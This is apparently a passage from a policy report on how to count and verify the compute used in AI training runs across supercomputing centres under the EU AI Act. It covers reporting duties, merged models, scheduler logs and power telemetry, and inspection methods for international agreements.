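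Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization. Google's announcement does not give the number of training tokens, but a model of that size would need about 139 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations.

Developers have also trained models on computers linked over the internet. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The next table compares the runs for which a total or an upper limit can be calculated.

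| Run | Where it trained | Parameters | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palanciyan and colleagues | Three supercomputers | 0.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1/650,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Four supercomputers | 7 billion | At most 1.1 × 10^22, fine-tuning only | 1/900 |
| Douillard and colleagues | Eight separate groups of chips | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 1/330 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Three continents | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/170 |

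A joint project that starts from an existing model can be much closer to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because the compute already used to train that model counts towards the total. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone who continued training it would pass the threshold after another 3.7 × 10^24. The EU's rules do not cover models used only for national security, but the same calculation would apply to a civilian consortium that released its model in Europe.

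### Who reports the total

The guidelines place the duty to notify the European Commission on the model's provider. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. For a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may choose the consortium instead after looking at the case. A centre that only supplies computing time would not normally have to notify the Commission.

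No single centre can calculate the total from its own records, so the coordinator has to collect the figures from every site. It should estimate the total before the main training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. In the example with Frontier, Aurora and Alps, it would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because the guidelines ask for two significant figures.

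A coordinator may find total compute easier to forecast than each site's share. Palanciyan and colleagues used a system that handed out blocks of data as each site became ready, without assigning shares in advance. Frontier processed 58% of the blocks, LUMI 32% and Snellius 11%. The planned number of parameters and tokens would have given a good forecast of the model's total compute, but not of any one centre's share.

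When independent organisations train a model one after another, the European Commission generally treats a later organisation as a new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24.

Under this test, the guidelines do not always make clear who would have to report a model that passes the threshold. Suppose one organisation trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second organisation would normally not become a provider. The first organisation's own training stayed below the threshold.

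### How double counting arises

Double counting is most likely when a model moves from one centre to another. Suppose the first centre performs 4 × 10^24 operations and the second adds 3 × 10^24. The second correctly reports a cumulative total of 7 × 10^24. If a regulator adds the first centre's report to that total, the result is 1.1 × 10^25, which wrongly puts the model above the threshold. Centres can prevent this by reporting their own operations separately from those performed at earlier centres.

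Token counts can cause a similar error. In the system used by Palanciyan and colleagues, every site stores the whole dataset but trains on only part of it. If each site reported the size of its dataset as D, the sum would be three times too high.

If a model trains on the same data more than once, every pass counts toward the compute total. Palanciyan and colleagues designed their system to prevent this because repetition would give some text too much influence on the model. When a site dropped out, other sites took over its unfinished blocks. Only 1.2% of the blocks were reassigned, so it makes little difference whether the total includes the interrupted work.

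Centres also count chips differently. The run by Li and colleagues used "over 1,700" GPUs if each half of an accelerator in Aurora and Frontier is counted as one GPU. The four machines contributed 1,788 GPUs by that count but only 1,148 full accelerators.

Dividing a known total among sites by chip count can be just as misleading. Li and colleagues tested 64 nodes of Perlmutter with two versions of the A100 chip, which have the same peak speed but different amounts of memory. The 80-gigabyte version processed about 1,200 samples per second and the 40-gigabyte version about 250, because the smaller memory required much more communication. Two centres with the same number of A100 chips could therefore contribute very different shares of the work.

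### Models combined after training

Developers can also train several models separately and then average or otherwise combine their parameters to make one new model, which is called model merging. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute used to train all the combined parameters.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advise that if the models started from the same base, the developer should count the base once and add the operations specific to each model. The same method works for averaging several checkpoints from one run, since each checkpoint includes all the training that produced the previous one.

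They recommend that the developer of a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models count only the part with the largest training compute. If ten models each took 10^25 operations, the assembled model would also count as 10^25, not 10^26. The Commission's guidelines make no such exception. They count the compute used to train existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model, which suggests a total of 10^26 if the ten models had no training in common.

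The choice can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose three centres each start with a copy of a base model that took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and train their copies with a further 2 × 10^24, 2.5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 operations.

| Method | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the full totals of all three models | 1.95 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Count the base once and add the later training | 1.15 × 10^25 | Yes |
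| Count only the largest model | 7 × 10^24 | No |

The first method counts the base three times. Erben and colleagues recommend the second for merged models and the third for an assembled mixture-of-experts. The second is also the most natural reading of the Commission's guidelines for both kinds of combination. Under all three methods, any training after the models are combined would add to the total.

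Erben and colleagues argue that an assembled model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had, so adding all their compute would exaggerate what it can do. They also expect merging to increase capabilities more slowly than compute, yet in that case they still add the compute from distinct training. They acknowledge that counting only the largest part of an assembled model could leave out much of the compute when the other parts are nearly as large, and suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if developers exploit it.

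Low-communication training is another reason to add the distinct compute. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats DiLoCo's averaging step as a form of model merging. If eight sites average their models every 100 batches, the total clearly includes the work of all eight, and they perform the same number of operations if they average only once, at the end, as in ordinary merging. Counting the shared base once and adding each site's later training gives the same total in both cases, while counting only the largest contribution would omit up to seven-eighths of the work done after the sites separated.

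## Records that show what a shared machine computed

Before a centre can report its share of a model's training, it has to separate that work from everything else its machine computed. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) reports 75,703 GPU jobs in March 2025 on Perlmutter, a US machine with A100 chips, after excluding staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that hardly used the GPUs. The total output of a machine running so many jobs is poor evidence about any one model.

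### What each record contains

The scheduler, which queues jobs and assigns nodes to them, records the account that submitted each job, the nodes the job occupied, its start and end times, and whether it failed. This log is good evidence of node-hours because centres use it to charge projects for their time.

Job records are weaker evidence of who ran a job. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) covers a Harvard cluster where 1,611 users submitted about 7 million jobs in under four weeks. AI agents and people shared the same accounts, so the researchers had to infer from activity on the login computers whether an agent or a person had submitted a job.

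The log also doesn't show whether a job used the chips it occupied. Perlmutter assigns all four GPUs in a node even to a job that needs only one, and 12% of the four-GPU jobs never used three of them. *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues) found that 53% of 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs at Indiana University never used any.

Hardware counters fill part of this gap. On Perlmutter, monitoring software reads them every 10 seconds. Separate counters cover the FP16, FP32 and FP64 circuits and the matrix units (Nvidia's tensor cores), and each gives the share of clock cycles in which that type of circuit was active. Cankur and colleagues multiplied this share by the circuit's peak speed to estimate FLOP/s. Because the readings don't include job numbers, they matched the readings to the scheduler log by node and time.

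The counter for the matrix units does not record which number format they used. If an A100's matrix units are active 40% of the time, the estimate is 125 trillion FLOP/s for BF16 but only 7.8 trillion for FP64. The FP16 counter cannot be used to identify the format, because it covers a different circuit. Only 178 of the Perlmutter jobs used that circuit noticeably, and an inspector who relied on its counter to find AI training would miss nearly all of it.

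Power meters measure energy, which an inspector can convert into operations only roughly. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) reports that a node on Polaris, another US machine with A100 chips, draws up to about 2,200 watts, of which its four GPUs account for up to 1,600. At full power, such nodes would use about 9.8 gigawatt-hours to perform 10^25 BF16 operations at 50% utilization, and twice as much at 25%. Higher energy use does not reliably mean more arithmetic. Cankur and colleagues found that jobs limited by memory speed tended to use more energy per GPU-hour than jobs limited by arithmetic.

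Unlike the other records, the training team's own logs include the number of parameters and the number of tokens processed. They also show which jobs trained the same model. Coles and colleagues describe how, during the Apertus run on Alps, the launch scripts saved a checkpoint shortly before each job's time limit so that the next job could continue from it. The scheduler log lists such a run as a long series of separate jobs.

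### From a job log to an operation count

Suppose the scheduler log on Alps contains these three jobs from one account. The entries are invented.

| Job | Nodes | Hours | Result | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 | 12 | Completed | 49,152 |
| B | 1,024 | 0.5 | Failed | 2,048 |
| C | 512 | 12 | Completed | 24,576 |
| Total | | | | 75,776 |

The log lists the nodes and the hours, and each node has four chips. Adding the jobs together assumes that all three trained the same model. Multiplying the total chip-hours by 3,600 seconds per hour and by the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s gives 2.7 × 10^23 operations at 100% utilization, assuming the program trained in BF16. The actual number of operations depends on the utilization, U, which is not in the log.

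| Evidence | Further assumption | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | 31% utilization, as in the first Apertus run | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Scheduler log | 17% utilization, as in Apertus 1.5 including interruptions | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Counters: matrix units active 35% of the time | Chips ran at their rated clock speed | 9.4 × 10^22 |
| The same counters | A quarter of the operations were repeated to save memory | 7.1 × 10^22 |
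| Team's log: 70 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens | The log is honest and complete | 7.1 × 10^22 |

The last two figures agree only because the example was built that way. On Alps itself, the counter estimate would probably be too high, because a power cap keeps the chips below their rated clock speed.

The scheduler log can expose a large understatement but not a moderate one. If the team claimed only 17 billion tokens, the implied utilization would be below 3%, and an inspector would want an explanation. A claim of 100 billion tokens would imply about 16% utilization, close to what Apertus 1.5 achieved. The team could therefore hide about 40% of its operations without arousing suspicion.

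In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures cannot reliably detect fraud. They also suggest checking those figures against energy use, which the AI Act already requires developers to document, and against the records of whoever supplied the computing time. At a public centre, the supplier is usually independent of the training team, so its scheduler log is more valuable than a company's log of its own cluster.

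### Telling training from simulation

The simplest way to classify a job is by the program it runs. Weakley and colleagues used XALT, a tool that records which programs and libraries each job loads, and found 645 different applications in jobs that used GPUs. A panel of experts read the project descriptions and judged that 53% of the applications belonged to AI work. Those applications accounted for 63% of the running time. Almost all of that time went to Python programs. Scientists also use Python for many other purposes, so the program's name alone would have been little help in identifying AI work.

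The records behind this work sometimes attributed the activity of both GPUs on a node to each of the two jobs sharing it. The database also cut off any entry longer than 65,535 characters. This affected few jobs, but long jobs on many GPUs are the most likely to exceed the limit, and they matter most for a training total.

Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, counted every job on the GPU nodes of Lisa, a Dutch research cluster, as machine learning, because over 90% of such jobs loaded libraries such as PyTorch or CUDA. Simulations also use CUDA, Nvidia's general programming system, so the true share may be lower. By this definition, machine learning made up about 9% of submitted jobs but used 39% of the energy. The method could not distinguish machine learning from other jobs on Frontier, where every compute node has GPUs.

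Counters give a better idea of the arithmetic jobs performed. On Perlmutter, 44% of jobs used only the FP64 circuits, and 18% used FP64 together with the matrix units. About 9% used the matrix units alone or with FP32, a pattern typical of AI. But simulations can also use the matrix units for FP64. Cankur and colleagues had no labels showing which jobs were training, so nobody can calculate from these figures how accurately counters identify training.

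Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran 3,430 labelled training jobs with 26 types of neural network for *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They recorded seven GPU measurements, including power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier identified the type of network 93% of the time using data from a minute in the middle of a job. The best result using the first minute was 83%, possibly because loading data looks similar for all networks. The labelled set contained no simulations, so the test shows that a classifier can distinguish types of network from each other, but not whether it can distinguish them from a simulation such as a climate model.

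Power measurements have produced higher accuracy, but on simpler problems. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They sampled the power 10 million times per second, and the useful patterns were mostly below 20,000 cycles per second. A centre that records power every 10 or 30 seconds would miss those patterns and need new sensors.

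A sensor can also cover more than one chip. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) identified programs running on a whole rack from one power sensor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses the meter of an entire facility. It models the facility's power draw as one large training run on top of smaller training and fine-tuning runs, and compares this with the draw when inference replaces the large run. The smaller training runs make the large one harder to detect because their power draw can have a similar rhythm. Scientific simulations could do the same, because many of them also alternate regularly between calculation and communication.

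A classifier built on one type of record may not work on another. *Minos* (2026) sorted GPU programs into classes by their performance counters and found that these classes did not match the programs' power patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. Such classifiers may also be rare. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) found that none of the centres it studied used machine learning to classify jobs in routine operation.

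An inspector should add up each project's node-hours and examine the largest projects by hand, rather than try to label every job correctly. On Perlmutter, 85% of jobs used a single node, and none ran longer than 48 hours. Even at peak 16-bit speed, one node would perform only 2.2 × 10^20 operations in 48 hours, so reaching 10^25 would take more than 46,000 such jobs. Adding up node-hours by project can miss a team that spreads its work over many accounts, but a public centre reviews applications for large amounts of time and knows who is behind them.

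### Jobs that mix simulation and learning

Some projects have no single correct label. *Aurora* describes early projects on the Aurora supercomputer that combined compiled simulation programs with AI training, inference, or both. In *Employing Artificial Intelligence to Steer Exascale Workflows with Colmena* (2024), an AI model helps choose which molecules to simulate next. The workflow switches between simulation and inference, and these tasks need such different resources that researchers have tested ways to run several on one node.

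The scheduler may record simulation, training and inference as one job. Counters averaged over that job would show both FP64 and matrix-unit activity, much like a simulation that uses the matrix units. Averaging over shorter intervals helps separate the tasks if they run one after another, but not if they run at the same time. Even when the tasks can be separated from the simulation, matrix-unit activity could come from either training or inference, and inference that only steers a simulation does not train the model.

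Mislabelling a job can greatly change the count. Suppose a job on Aurora spends 80% of its time on an FP64 simulation and 20% on training, at the speeds measured for two programs on that machine: 74 trillion FLOP/s per node for the simulation and 1,012 trillion for training. Training then accounts for 77% of the operations. An operator who labelled the job as simulation, because that took most of its time, would leave out all the training operations. One who labelled the whole job as training and applied the training speed throughout would report five times the actual number of training operations.

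The best remedy is for the project to record when each task starts and stops. Schedulers can log separate steps within a job, and Cankur and colleagues matched counter readings to those steps as well as whole jobs. A workflow that launches training as its own step would therefore leave a usable record with almost no overhead.

### Shared chips and very large logs

Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can measure GPU utilization separately for several processes on one chip. If a chip trains one model in FP16 while it runs another in FP8, the measured activity covers both. The Indiana system recorded how long each process kept a GPU active, but not how much arithmetic the process did.

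Developers could avoid the problem by running work that counts and work that doesn't on separate hardware, though Erben and colleagues warn that this may slow communication. The Apertus team did something similar, training on one partition of Alps and using another, with older chips, mainly for data preparation, evaluation and inference. A scheduler log that names the partition separates much of the work that doesn't count towards a legal total from the work that does.

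Erben and colleagues consider it impractical to submit a log for each GPU in very large runs, because hardware fails about every 30 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. They would instead let developers report the average number of GPUs taking part, the average utilization and the total running time.

Multiplying the average number of chips by average utilization can give the wrong total if utilization changes with the number of chips. If a run spends half its time on 4,000 chips at 20% utilization and half on 2,000 chips at 40%, this method overstates the total by 12.5%. Weighting utilization by chip-hours removes the error. A centre could also report daily totals and keep the detailed records for an inspector who wants to check a sample.

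### Verification methods for international agreements

An agreement with a compute cap would need stronger checks than a company's report to a regulator. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. The table lists some of the methods in the eight proposals they compared, with notes in the last column on how each would suit a public supercomputing centre.

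| Method | Proposals that include it | Use at a public centre |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 | Practical; staff can show them the machine and its logs |
| Reports of compute use | 5 | Practical; the centre already records node-hours by project |
| Approval before training | 4 | Practical; large projects already apply for time |
| Rerunning declared work | 3 | Possible if the team keeps its code, data and checkpoints |
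| Verification built into chips | 4 | Difficult on machines whose chips lack the necessary features |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 | Unnecessary; the location is public |

An inspector could check part of a training run by repeating it. For the first Apertus run, the inspector could start from a saved checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next one (about 24 minutes on 4,096 chips) and compare the results, allowing for small rounding differences. This would take about 1,600 chip-hours, compared with over 6 million for the whole run. It would confirm what the program did in that segment, and the inspector could count similar segments from the scheduler log.

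Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring of known facilities to remain workable even under low caps, because inspectors can shut a facility down as a last resort. At a public centre, a shutdown would also stop hundreds of unrelated projects. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, so it does not apply to LineShine, which has none.

They consider hidden facilities the hardest part. Only one study supports the estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At 50% utilization, a facility a tenth that size would reach 10^25 operations in about eight months, and 10^24, the lowest proposed cap, in just over three weeks. Detailed usage records at public centres cannot reveal such a facility.

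### Classified machines

On a classified machine, the centre may keep equally good records, but outsiders cannot see them. El Capitan's location, chip count and peak speed are public, but most of its work is secret. The public figures imply that it could perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in a year at 30% of its 16-bit peak. The amount used to train any one model in that year could be anywhere between zero and that total. At that rate, the machine would reach 10^26 operations in about three months, so outsiders cannot confirm from the public figures that it has stayed below any of the current legal thresholds.

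Independent records are also harder to obtain. If the laboratory that trains the model also runs the machine, the scheduler log does not come from a separate party. Erben and colleagues note the same weakness when an AI company owns its cloud provider. They also suggest estimating a model's training compute from its test results, but that requires access to the model.

Measuring power from outside would avoid the need to read the logs, but nobody outside a weapons laboratory could test a classifier on the secret simulations it would have to recognise. The laboratory would also have good reason to keep the power trace secret if the trace can identify programs, as the experiments on single chips and racks suggest.

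A government could instead let inspectors with security clearance read the logs and publish only each model's total, or a statement that no model exceeded the limit. That might satisfy a domestic regulator, but a foreign government would have to trust inspectors it did not choose. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They also do not assess sovereignty objections, which may rule out foreign inspectors at a weapons laboratory regardless of any technical limits.
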